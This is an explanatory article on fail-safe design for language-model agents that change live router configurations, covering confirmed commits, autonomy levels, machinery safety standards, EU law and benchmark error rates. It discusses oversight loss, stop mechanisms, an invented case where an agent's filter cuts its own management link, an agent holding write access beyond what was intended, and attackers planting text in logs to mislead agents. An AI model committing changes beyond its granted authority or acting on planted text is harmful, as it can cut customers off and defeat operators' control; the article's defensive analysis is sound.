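# Fail-safe and fallback design for AI agents that change live network configurations

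## How an AI agent changes a live network

Fail-safe design means building a system so that when part of it fails, the whole ends up in the least harmful condition available. Network operators now need it for AI agents. For decades, engineers changed the settings of routers, firewalls and name servers by hand or with scripts, but agents have begun to take over parts of this work. An agent here is a program built on a language model, the technology behind chatbots, that reads the state of the network, decides on a change and calls software tools to make it. A wrong change can cut customers off. It can also cut the connection that the agent or its supervising engineers would need to repair the mistake. An operator therefore has to decide in advance whether a network that nobody can reach will keep its last settings, return to earlier ones, or send traffic another way.

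### What a router's configuration controls

A router joins networks. Data crosses a network in small blocks called packets, each with a destination address. The router receives packets on one connection and sends them out on another. Its configuration is all the settings that govern this work: the addresses of its connections, the neighbouring routers it exchanges routes with, the accounts that may log in, and its filters, which are lists of rules for accepting or dropping packets.

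A router does three jobs at once. Forwarding means looking up each packet's destination in a table and sending the packet on. Route computation fills that table. Routers exchange messages about which destinations they can reach, and each works out its own best paths. Management lets people and programs read the router's state and change its settings. Software-defined networking, which gives software a larger part in running networks, builds on the separation of forwarding from the control functions above it, as Haleplidis explains in *SDN*. Management can also fail separately, so a router may forward packets for hours after losing its management connection, or answer every management command promptly while dropping all its customers' packets. The management link, which carries configuration changes to the device, often shares cables with customer traffic because a separate network costs money.

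Devices that use NETCONF, the standard protocol defined by Enns, Bjorklund and colleagues in *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)*, can hold up to three copies of the configuration. The running configuration is the one the device is using. Netconf Central's *Network Configuration Protocol* describes it as the entire active configuration and the only standard copy that every device must have. The candidate configuration is a draft that an engineer or an agent can edit without affecting traffic until a commit makes it the running configuration. The startup configuration is what the device loads when it boots. If a device keeps a separate startup copy, a change that is committed but not saved there is lost at the next reboot. This is usually inconvenient, but occasionally it removes a harmful change. A device without a candidate copy has to accept edits directly to the running configuration,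 so each edit takes effect immediately, with no draft to inspect first.

An appendix to a draft of the same standard from the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards) lists the steps for changing the configuration of one device. The operator takes a lock so that nobody else can edit the configuration, checkpoints the running configuration, and loads and validates the new one. The operator then changes the running configuration, tests it, makes it permanent and releases the lock.

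A change on one router can alter routes on many. Each neighbour receives the new routing information, recomputes its table and passes the information on until all the routers have settled on new paths, a process called convergence. During convergence, some packets loop or reach a router that has no path for them. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, point out that updates in the wrong order can create unsafe conditions even when the final state is correct. Convergence also makes a change harder to judge, since an agent that measures traffic a few seconds after a commit may be measuring the transition rather than the result.

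### The agent's loop

Suppose customers in one city complain of slow connections. The agent reads telemetry (the counters, logs and alarms that devices report) and finds one of two parallel links full and the other nearly idle. It concludes that a preference setting someone changed the day before is sending everything down one link, and drafts a correction in the candidate configuration. The draft is then checked, preferably by separate software such as Batfish, which works out where packets would go if the configuration took effect. The agent or a person commits the change, and the agent reads the counters again to see whether the load has evened out. If it has not, the agent makes a new diagnosis and repeats the process.

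Bilal and colleagues write this loop down as a control problem under partial information. The network has a true state $x_t$ at time $t$, which nobody sees directly. Tools return observations $o_t$ that depend on that state, and the agent takes an action $a_t$. Two probabilities and a limit on the action make up the model:

$$\Pr(o_t \mid x_t), \qquad \Pr(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t), \qquad a_t \in \mathcal{A}_k$$

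The next state thus depends on the present state, the action, and chance. The set $\mathcal{A}_k$ contains the actions the agent may take at autonomy level $k$. It is defined by the tools the agent may read with, the tools it may write with, and the gates it cannot bypass (policy checks, approvals, rollout rules). The notation is meant only as a vocabulary and proves nothing about any particular agent, but it helps identify two weak points. First, the agent acts on the observation $o_t$, not the state $x_t$, so a stale counter can lead to a harmful change even when the agent's reasoning is sound. Second, in most networks the observations come back over the same link that carries the commit, so if $a_t$ breaks that link, the agent loses the evidence that the action broke it.

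### Proposing and committing

The network stays unchanged until the agent's loop reaches the commit. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of language-model agents on the distinction between a proposal, which may be a diagnosis, a draft configuration or a rollout plan, and commit authority, the power to approve a proposal for the operational network. It grades delegation on five levels. At C0, people choose and approve every substantive action. At C1, the system proposes and a person approves. At C2, the system handles routine tasks by itself within fixed limits and passes unusual cases to a person. C3 widens the scope and drops approval of single actions. At C4, the network governs itself within a declared domain.

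Published evidence suggests that most agents in 2026 investigate problems or propose changes but lack the authority to commit them. The diagnostic assistants that Zhang and colleagues found in production, including one that locates failures in Alibaba Cloud's network, are at C0. Confucius, a network-management system with two years of production use and more than 60 applications, reaches C2. It carries out approved workflows, and the system validates a workflow before any step that may change the network, but the authority to commit stays outside the agent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support giving such agents direct, end-to-end authority over operational networks. Bilal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their review of 13 working systems, which covers cloud operations as well as networks. One system could only read, seven could investigate with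 tools, and five could propose or make changes within limits. Four of those five ran only in controlled settings such as testbeds. No study in the review tested the whole chain from proposal through independent verification and execution to rollback, the restoring of an earlier configuration. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that published papers are an imperfect guide to practice because some companies never describe the agents they run.

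Some agents are allowed to commit changes, but only within a narrow scope. *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (Telecoms Tech News, 2026) describes a system that Australia's NBN Co runs with Ericsson to counter atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades fixed wireless service. An AI agent predicts the degradation, isolates the cause, and generates and carries out a fix, with automatic rollback and without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". TM Forum, an industry body that grades network autonomy from 0 to 5, validated the system at Level 4, where software analyses, decides and executes while people still set the objective. The grade covers one service in one part of the network. By June 2026 TM Forum had awarded 40 such validations to 17 operators.

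Companies score lower when rated as a whole. In a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, which Fierce Network reported in *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall. The same article cites an Accenture study that placed 79% of telecoms operators at Level 0 or 1. The two results differ too much for sampling alone to explain, and TM Forum itself considers its evaluation tool too subjective. The levels also cover ordinary automation, so they give at best an upper limit on what language-model agents do.

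Vendors' surveys suggest bolder use of agents. Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026) reported that 51% of organisations that use AI have agents in production for network operations. Cisco sells network equipment, and "in production" could mean that an agent commits changes or only drafts them. Only 24% of its respondents endorsed full autonomy without human oversight, and they still wanted approval gates and a way to override the agent. *The end of the human in the loop* reports a survey of 200 executives by another vendor, Extreme Networks. In that survey, 60% of organisations kept a person in the loop, though 57% of the executives expected to remove people from it within a year.

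Other surveys asked how much autonomy respondents wanted AI to have. In *AI-Driven NetOps*, McGillicuddy (2026) surveyed 458 IT professionals and found that 47.6% wanted extensive use of AI that acts on the network without human involvement, while 50.0% wanted this only for low-risk operations. Many engineers don't seem to consider configuration changes low-risk. A network tools architect at a large retailer told him, "I would not ask AI to decide on a config change." An IDC survey of 516 respondents, which TechTarget covered in *10 insights on AI adoption in network operations* (2026), found a similar division, with 46% favouring tools that decide and execute and 41% favouring tools that only guide.

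An agent meant only to propose changes can still make them if its login has write access. Network World reported on a product from the automation company BackBox that runs no AI-generated change until an administrator approves it. BackBox's chief executive said a large service provider discovered it had in effect given an AI system enough access to start changing the network on its own. The story is second-hand, comes from a seller of approval software, and doesn't name the provider. But this can happen in an ordinary way, when someone grants an account broad rights for convenience and later connects an agent to it.

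### Three losses

An agent that manages a network can lose control of it in three quite different ways, and a fallback has to be designed for a particular failure.

The agent itself can stop working if its host crashes or the language model behind it becomes unreachable. The routers then keep forwarding on their running configurations and receive no new changes, so the stoppage does little harm unless it happens midway through a job and leaves one router on new settings and its partner on old ones. An agent that makes mistakes is more dangerous because it keeps committing changes, but engineers who can see a mistake can still reverse it.

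If the management link fails, the agent keeps running but cannot reach the device. The device keeps using its last committed configuration, even if it is wrong. Engineers who depend on the same link cannot reach the device either, so any fix has to come from the device itself or over another path.

Oversight can fail while the agent still has write access. Oversight here means the people and monitoring systems that can see, approve, stop or reverse what the agent does. A dashboard may freeze on old data, or the engineer on call may lose the connection to the stop control. Neither event interrupts the agent's session with the routers, so the agent keeps making changes.

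This loss of oversight has no close counterpart in a script that runs once and ends, an approach Zhang and colleagues call open-loop automation, meaning predefined execution without correction from feedback. If the script's supervisor disappears halfway through, at worst the remaining lines run, which somebody could have read beforehand, and then it stops. An agent reads the result of its own change, draws a new conclusion and composes another change that no person has reviewed, and it continues this way for as long as its credentials last.

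Google's B4 traffic-engineering controller, an example of conventional control software, is partly comparable to an AI agent because it acts continuously on feedback and would keep doing so without human supervision. But B4 optimises stated objectives over a model of its domain, and its designers can say beforehand what kinds of action it will take. A language-model agent with general write access can issue any command in the device's command set. An agent that can only propose changes avoids most of the problem, since nothing happens without approval, provided that the approval system does not treat a lack of response as approval.

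### An illustrative case: routers E1 and E2

This example and its numbers are invented. An agent runs in a cloud region, a group of data centres from which a cloud company rents out computing. It manages an edge router, E1, through which customers' traffic enters and leaves the region, and it reaches E1 over a link that also carries that traffic. A second edge router, E2, can take over the traffic. The service's tolerable time, which is how long it can lose traffic before the harm becomes unacceptable, is 300 seconds. Routes take 60 seconds to converge.

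The agent sees apparent signs of an attack, drafts a filter for E1 to drop the hostile packets, and commits it. One overly broad rule also matches the agent's own management session and disconnects it.

The effect on customers depends on what else the rule matches. If it drops only management packets, E1 keeps forwarding traffic as before, but the operator can no longer fix whatever goes wrong next. If it also drops customers' packets, the 300 seconds start immediately. Convergence takes 60 seconds when traffic moves to E2, so the operator has at most 300 − 60 = 240 seconds to notice the loss, decide to move the traffic and start the move. The move may well not start automatically, because if the filter lets routing messages through, E1 keeps advertising routes it cannot serve and its neighbours keep sending it traffic.

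The agent sees only a timeout, which a crashed router, a cut cable or the agent's own filter could each have caused. Retrying does not help, and the filter also blocks an engineer who tries to log in over the same link. A reboot would clear the filter if the agent had not yet saved it to the startup configuration, but someone would have to reach the power switch. A confirmed commit, which the device reverses unless it receives a confirmation before a deadline, would have removed the filter without anyone reaching E1.

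The agent's error has already cut the management link, and it can cause further damage. If monitoring data from both routers also travels over E1's link and the filter drops it, the engineers' screens show old readings while the agent still has a working session with E2. If the agent then concludes that the attack made E1 stop responding, it may install the same filter on E2, leaving no router to take the traffic.

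## What machinery safety standards and the law require

Factory engineers dealt with a version of the E1 problem long before network operators did. A press or a robot can injure people when its controller fails, so designers decide in advance what the machine will do if the controller, a sensor or a cable stops working. International standards describe how to do this, and European Union law imposes some of the same requirements. Almost none of these rules apply to routers, but they cover in detail lost links, absent supervisors and controllers that nobody can fully trust.

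### Functional safety

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical and electronic equipment acting correctly when needed. A light curtain, for example, is a row of beams that stops a press when a hand interrupts one of them. It protects people only if it works, whereas a steel fence around the press protects them without having to act. IEC 62061 and ISO 13849-1 apply this approach to machinery. ISO 13849-1, from the International Organization for Standardization, also covers hydraulic and pneumatic parts.

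A designer starts from a hazard, which the European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023) defines as a potential source of injury or damage to health. At the press, the hazard is the closing tool. The designer then specifies a safety function, an action that reduces the risk and whose failure could increase it. The function must be specific enough to test, such as "When a hand interrupts a beam, stop the tool within half a second" rather than "Operate the press safely." It puts the press in its safe state, with the tool still and the drive unpowered.

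The press also has an ordinary controller that runs the production cycle. The light curtain normally has its own logic and switch for cutting the power, so a fault in the production program cannot disable it. IEC 61508 lets a designer combine the two, but the whole combination must then meet the requirements for safety equipment. The standard also requires a designer to develop the ordinary controller as a safety system in its own right before claiming that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours.

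In a network, the agent has the role of the ordinary controller. However well it performs, a designer following IEC 61508 would give it little credit in the safety argument and would rely on a separate safeguard.

### Safety integrity levels

A safety function has to be more reliable when the risk it controls is greater. IEC 61508 grades this reliability in four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. If a function has to act no more than about once a year, as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant might, its reliability is measured by the probability that it fails when needed. For functions that act more often or continuously, the measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* describes a dangerous failure as one that leaves the system unable to carry out its safety function correctly.

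| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure per demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

According to Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, a SIL 2 function may fail dangerously at most once in 100 demands or, if it acts often, once in a million hours. ISO 13849-1 instead uses performance levels from a to e. Level d covers the same range of hourly dangerous failure rates as SIL 2, and level e the same as SIL 3.

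Besides the numerical target, the automation company ABB lists two further conditions for a SIL. The first is architectural and covers how many hardware faults the system tolerates and what share of its failures are safe. The second, systematic capability, covers the methods engineers used to design and build the function. This second condition exists because equipment fails for different reasons. Relays wear out at measurable rates, but a program fails when it meets a situation its programmers handled wrongly, and it fails the same way each time. IEC 61508 therefore controls software mainly by prescribing how people specify, write and test it.

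### Ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine. A category 0 stop cuts power to the drives immediately, and the machine comes to rest without further control. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the drives have brought the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts it. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on afterwards. The European Union's Machinery Regulation allows a stop that leaves the power on when operations require one, but the stopped condition must be monitored and maintained.

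The emergency stop, usually a red button, has its own standard, ISO 13850. It must use stop category 0 or 1, work in every operating mode and override other commands. After the button is released, the machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately restarts it. The Machinery Regulation has similar rules, under which emergency stops must back up other safeguards, not replace them. An emergency stop helps only if someone sees the danger in time and can reach the button.

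No standard defines these categories for network agents, but an operator could stop an agent in three similar ways, all of which leave the routers forwarding traffic. Revoking the agent's credentials immediately resembles category 0. This is quick and doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but it may interrupt a job halfway. In a stop resembling category 1, separate software could finish or undo the current step before revoking the credentials. In one resembling category 2, the agent keeps its session and can read the network's state but cannot commit changes, and another system has to keep checking that commits are still blocked.

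### Reaction time as a physical limit

A light curtain is useless if a person can reach the tool before it stops. ISO 13855 turns this into a minimum distance between the curtain and the danger. In its 2024 edition the general formula is

$$S = K\,T + D_{DS} + Z$$

where $S$ is the minimum distance, $K$ is the speed at which a person or a hand approaches, and $T$ is the total time from detection to standstill. $D_{DS}$ allows for how far a person can reach past the sensor before it detects them, and $Z$ is a supplement for other factors in the particular installation, such as measurement error. The 2010 edition had a single term, $C$, in place of the last two.

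Suppose a person walks towards a press at 1,600 millimetres a second, the standard's usual walking speed. The press takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the allowance for reach is 150 millimetres, and no supplement applies. The curtain must stand at least 1,600 × 0.5 + 150 = 950 millimetres from the tool. If the stop signal had to wait 5 seconds for a language model's answer, $T$ would be 5.5 seconds and the distance 8,950 millimetres. Few factories could spare the space, so a slow controller cannot be part of this safety function even if its answers are always right.

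In a network, the corresponding limit is the tolerable time, which is 300 seconds in the E1 example. The section on time limits divides it among detection, decision and repair.

### Safety messages over an untrusted link

In many factories the light curtain sends its signal over the same network as production data. IEC 61784-3 covers safety messages on such networks. It treats the cables, switches and ordinary protocols between two safety devices as a "black channel", which may lose, repeat, reorder, delay, corrupt or misdeliver any message. The two devices have to detect these errors themselves.

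The sender gives each message a sequence number, a connection identifier and a checksum (a short value calculated from the message's contents). The receiver recalculates the checksum to detect corruption. A gap in the sequence numbers reveals a lost message, a repeated number reveals a duplicate, and the identifier reveals a message meant for another device. The receiver also restarts a timer whenever a valid message arrives, and it goes to its safe state if the timer runs out. Silence therefore has the same effect as a stop command, whether the sender crashed or someone cut the cable.

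This protection also adds to $T$, because the receiver has to wait before it treats silence as a failure. If it waits 100 milliseconds, a person at walking speed covers 160 millimetres in that time, so the light curtain has to be that much further from the press. A shorter timeout reduces the distance, but late messages then stop production more often.

Communication errors also count toward the permitted rate of dangerous failures, and designers commonly allot them 1% of it. A SIL 3 function is limited to 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, so this leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour for undetected errors on the link.

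These measures have two gaps that matter for network agents. An ordinary checksum detects accidental damage but not tampering, because an attacker can alter a message and calculate a new checksum. A management link therefore also needs cryptographic protection. The measures also show only that a message arrived intact and on time, so the overly broad filter in the E1 example would have passed all of them.

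### AI in the functional-safety standards

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, contains very little about AI. Its third part, on software, has a table that grades design techniques for each SIL. For "artificial intelligence – fault correction", the table makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. A developer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice. From SIL 2 upwards, the table recommends a separate computer that monitors the main one. The entry on AI long predates language models and covers a narrower use, software that repairs its own faults. Work on a third edition has been under way for several years.

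The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 deals with AI directly and classifies it partly by its role. At usage level A, the AI is part of the safety-related system. At level B, engineers use it only while developing that system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by making it act more often. At level D, the AI is also outside the safety function, but is separated enough to prevent any such effect. The report also classifies AI technology by whether engineers can assess it. For Class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. For Class II they are not, but other known methods can fill the gap. For Class III, no known methods are adequate.

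Under this scheme, a network agent with an independent rollback timer protecting its changes would belong at level C, because each bad change triggers a rollback. If the agent itself decided whether to roll back, it would move to level A. A general-purpose language model in that role would most likely be in Class III, because nobody can yet show by inspection that such a model will behave correctly in situations outside its tests. Designers therefore have a strong reason to keep the rollback decision away from the agent.

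TR 5469 sets no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, with parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It sets the results manufacturers must achieve and leaves most technical detail to standards. Under its rule on lost communication, a connection that is interrupted, fluctuates or returns must not create a hazardous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly, its parameters must not change in an uncontrolled and dangerous way, and nothing may prevent it from stopping after a stop command.

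Network designers could easily overlook what happens when a connection returns. A controller might queue its commands during an outage and send them all when the link recovers, even if the network has since changed and the commands no longer fit.

The Regulation has stricter rules for mobile machines. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The last condition works like the watchdogs described in a later section.

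Autonomous mobile machines, which work without a driver's constant attention, must have a supervisory function where relevant. This function lets a person receive information from the machine remotely and stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor can use these commands only while they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. This requirement is the closest legal counterpart to a rule for an agent that loses oversight. In a network, the same rule would block every commit while the monitoring system was down. It would not require constant watching, since the Regulation describes the supervision as "non permanent".

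Control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. For all machines, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. According to the European Parliament's summary, an outside body must assess safety components that use self-evolving machine learning. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a language model whose parameters stay fixed after training.

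These machinery safety standards and laws do not cover routers. They generally define "machinery" as an assembly with at least one moving part, and the Regulation also excludes information technology equipment that the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover.

### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Its Annex III list of these includes systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which covers internet exchange points, providers of name services and cloud computing, and public communications networks.

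Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 15 requires resilience against errors and faults, which backup or fail-safe plans may provide. Neither article defines a safe state for a network or specifies how quickly the system must reach it. Stopping an agent does not remove a filter it has already installed, though an operator could read Article 14 as a requirement to stop the agent.

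These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new date for the systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. AI built into regulated products as a safety component has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

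The amendment also narrowed the definition of "safety component". According to a recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system fulfils a safety function when the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant solely for automation, performance optimisation or service efficiency do not count. A supplier who sells an agent to balance traffic between links would therefore seem to avoid the high-risk duties. Cooley qualifies this by saying that such functions avoid automatic classification if their failure poses no risk to health or safety, so an agent whose mistake could cut off emergency calls is a harder case. The AI Act's original recitals also exclude components used solely for cybersecurity, which could cover an agent that only filters attacks, like the one at E1.

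The Omnibus moved the main technical requirements for AI in machinery out of the AI Act. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. EUROGIP notes that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under that Regulation. A product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. Until such standards appear, manufacturers can rely on those adopted under the AI Act.

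### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives voluntary advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, power plants and traffic signals. Nine government agencies from seven countries published it in December 2025, led by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and its Australian counterpart. It explicitly covers language models and agents, and says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings because they can produce plausible but false information.

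CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should set thresholds for switching in advance. They should also keep a record of a known good state, plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system, and log the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, which would make the manual fallback unusable.

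The agencies prefer systems that send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI standing access back in. An agent that only proposes changes can work this way, but one that commits them needs access to the control network, and granting that access gives up part of the separation that the agencies recommend.

In this guidance, "safety" always means physical safety, so the advice against language models does not directly cover a telecoms company's routers. It becomes relevant when those routers carry the signals that operate a dam or a power grid.

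### Where the comparison with networks fails

Most machines become safe when they stop. Stopping a network may cut off hospitals, payments and emergency calls, so an operator who shuts down a router to protect people from a bad configuration may harm them instead. Network operators therefore can't simply copy the usual industrial fallback, but they can still use functional safety methods, which also cover machines that are dangerous without power. A crane with a magnetic grip, for example, drops its load when the power fails, and the Machinery Regulation specifically requires that a lost connection must not let a held piece fall. IEC 61508 also recognises that some safe states last only while the equipment is continuously controlled. For a network, the safe state usually has to be one in which traffic still flows, and a later section compares the candidates.

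A deeper mismatch is that IEC 61508 discourages something similar to convergence, the process that lets a network survive a failed link. Its table of software techniques recommends against "dynamic reconfiguration" from SIL 2 upwards, because a system that rearranges itself is hard to test in every arrangement. An engineer who followed the table literally would have to remove convergence, which most networks need to keep running.

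IEC 61508 defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A company that loses its online shop for an hour has lost money but suffered none of these harms. Most outages are like this, so network operators generally have no duty to carry out a functional-safety analysis, and a safety assessor would have no agreed way to choose a SIL in such cases.

Then there is the failure probability. Suppose an engineer wants to show by testing that an agent makes a dangerous error in fewer than a fraction $p$ of its changes. An agent that errs with probability $p$ would pass $n$ independent tests without an error with probability $(1-p)^n$. To have 95% confidence that the true figure is below $p$, the engineer needs

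$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

tests, all without an error. For the upper limit of SIL 2, where $p$ is 0.01, that is about 300 tests, and for SIL 3 about 3,000. A laboratory could run these in days. The hourly figures are much harder to reach, because a limit of one failure in a million hours requires three million hours without failure, or about 342 years. Running 342 copies for a year does not solve the problem if they all use the same model, since they would share its faults.

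The formula behind the 3,000 tests assumes that the tests represent the situations the agent will meet, that one result does not affect another, and that the agent stays the same afterwards. These assumptions may not hold. The supplier may update the model, an unusual fault may produce a combination of alarms that no test contained, or an attacker may write text into a log to mislead the agent. The test results describe the agent only under test conditions, and nobody has yet justified converting them into a SIL.

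### What network operators can still borrow

An operator can use the rest of the method without a failure probability for the agent. The operator can treat the agent as a source of demands on a simpler fallback, like a production controller in a factory, and the engineers can concentrate on making the fallback reliable.

In an invented example, an agent makes 2,000 changes a year, and one in 100 is bad enough to need the fallback. That is 20 demands a year, well above the limit of one for low demand, so the hourly column of the table applies. If the fallback fails once in every 100 demands, 0.2 bad changes a year get through, or one every five years. Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, this is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too frequent even for SIL 1. To get below the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵, the fallback could fail at most once in about 230 demands. If the agent made ten times as many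 changes with the same error rate, the fallback could fail only a tenth as often per demand. An agent that works faster than the engineers it replaces therefore needs a better fallback, even if its error rate per change is no higher than theirs.

The calculation still relies on a guess that the language model's error rate is 1 in 100, but an operator can correct that estimate within months by counting how often the fallback acts. A rollback timer is simple enough for engineers to test repeatedly, and its behaviour does not depend on how someone phrased a request.

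Borrowing the method has drawbacks, because a separate fallback needs equipment, maintenance and testing, and will sometimes act when nothing is wrong. A false stop in a factory interrupts production, and a false rollback in a network can remove a correct change and force the routers to converge again. These are reasons to keep fallbacks few and simple, and to reserve the strictest ones for changes that could cut off many customers or the management link.

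Applying the method to E1 gives a short specification. The hazard is a committed change that stops E1 forwarding customers' traffic and also cuts the link needed to repair it. The safety function is a confirmed commit, which must restore customers' traffic within the tolerable time. The commit's timer runs on E1, the agent's account cannot extend or cancel it, and separate software sends the confirmation only after checking that customers' packets get through. Engineers can test all of this by committing a deliberately bad filter to a spare router and not intervening.

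## How often agents get changes wrong, and how checks and staged rollout limit the damage

The error rate of 1 in 100 in the last section was a guess. Researchers have started to measure how often language models get network changes wrong, and on hard tasks the error rate is much higher. Nearly all of these tests use simulated or emulated networks, where mistakes do no harm. The tests are a better guide to the kinds of mistake that safeguards have to catch than to the error rate of any agent in service.

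### Repairing broken configurations

Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, built Cornetto, a set of 231 faulty networks for language models to repair. The layouts come from real networks of 20 to 754 nodes, but the configurations are synthetic because operators keep theirs secret. In each scenario, a program inserts one to eight faults into a working configuration. The faults come from a library of 27 types, such as a wrong subnet mask or a filter rule that drops everything arriving on a connection. An average network has about 16,000 lines of configuration, and the faults alter only 0.44% of them, but in the worst scenario they break half of what the network is supposed to do.

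The model receives the layout, the faulty configurations and a list of broken requirements, and must return its edits in a single answer. A requirement is a testable statement about traffic, for example that packets from router A can reach a certain block of addresses, cannot reach it, or always pass through router W on the way.

Two scores describe the result. Let $F$ be the number of broken requirements that the edits restore, $U$ the number they leave broken, and $R$ the number of working requirements they newly break. Then

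$$\text{fix score} = \frac{F}{F+U+R}, \qquad \text{regression score} = \frac{R}{F+U+R}$$

Suppose a network has 1,000 requirements and a fault breaks 40 of them. The model's edits restore 30, leave 10 broken and break 10 that had been working. Of these 50 requirements, the 30 restored give a fix score of 60%, and the 10 newly broken give a regression score of 20%. A repair counts as a complete success only with a fix score of 100% and no regressions.

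A regression score measures neither the probability that a change does harm nor the share of working requirements it breaks. The change in this example scored 20%, but it certainly did harm, and it broke about 1% of the 960 requirements that had been working. Averages are even harder to interpret, because an average of 1.3% over 231 scenarios could mean that three repairs were disastrous and the rest harmless, or that every repair did a little damage.

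GPT-5.2 did best of the nine models, with an average fix score of 57.8% and a regression score of 8.6%, but it completely repaired only 25.5% of the networks. Claude 4.5 Opus completely repaired almost as many, 24.3%, with a regression score of 3.5%, so an operator would probably prefer it despite its lower fix score of 44.2%. All the models did worse on larger networks, and when a scenario contained several faults, they often stopped after finding only some of them. Stronger models have since been released, so these scores may understate what current models can do.

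### How Batfish predicts forwarding

Protogeros and colleagues scored the repairs with Batfish, the verifier mentioned in the first section. It uses only the configuration files and doesn't connect to any router. Batfish translates the files, whose formats differ between manufacturers, into a common model. It then simulates the routers' exchange of routes until no router changes its choice of path. This produces a predicted forwarding table for each router.

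Cornetto's software turns these tables into a graph for each block of destination addresses, with an arrow from every router to the next one on the path. The requirements follow from the graph. A can reach the destination if the arrows from A lead to it, and its traffic always passes W if every route along those arrows goes through W. Running the same steps on the old and the new configuration shows which requirements a change would alter.

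This comparison is useful even if nobody has written down the network's requirements, because software can derive them from the current working configuration. In the E1 example, the comparison could have shown before the commit that the agent's host would no longer reach the router. But the check would have to cover management traffic specifically, because Cornetto's requirements concern whole blocks of addresses, and a filter that blocked only the management protocol might not violate any of them.

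A verifier can also approve a change that causes problems. Protogeros and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers support a limited range of protocols and sometimes model complex behaviour inaccurately, so a real router may treat the same configuration differently. Batfish predicts the state after the routers have settled, so it does not show the loops and packet losses that occur while they converge. It predicts paths but not how much traffic they will carry. The preference setting in the first section, which sent all the traffic down one of two parallel links, would pass any test of whether packets arrive.

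Cornetto's check also assumes that every link is working. A change that removes a backup path therefore passes, and the damage appears only when the main path fails, perhaps months later. Some verifiers can test a configuration against link failures, but this takes more computation.

### Agents that can call the verifier

Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, gave the same 231 scenarios to agents instead of asking for a single answer. An agent had up to 30 steps and could open configuration files as needed, edit a working copy and undo its edits. This setup alone raised GPT-5 mini's fix score from 33.9% to 45.2% and lowered its regression score from 13.3% to 4.4%.

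The researchers then let two of the models call the verifier while they worked:

| Model | Verifier feedback | Fix score | Regression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 20.0% | 2.9% |

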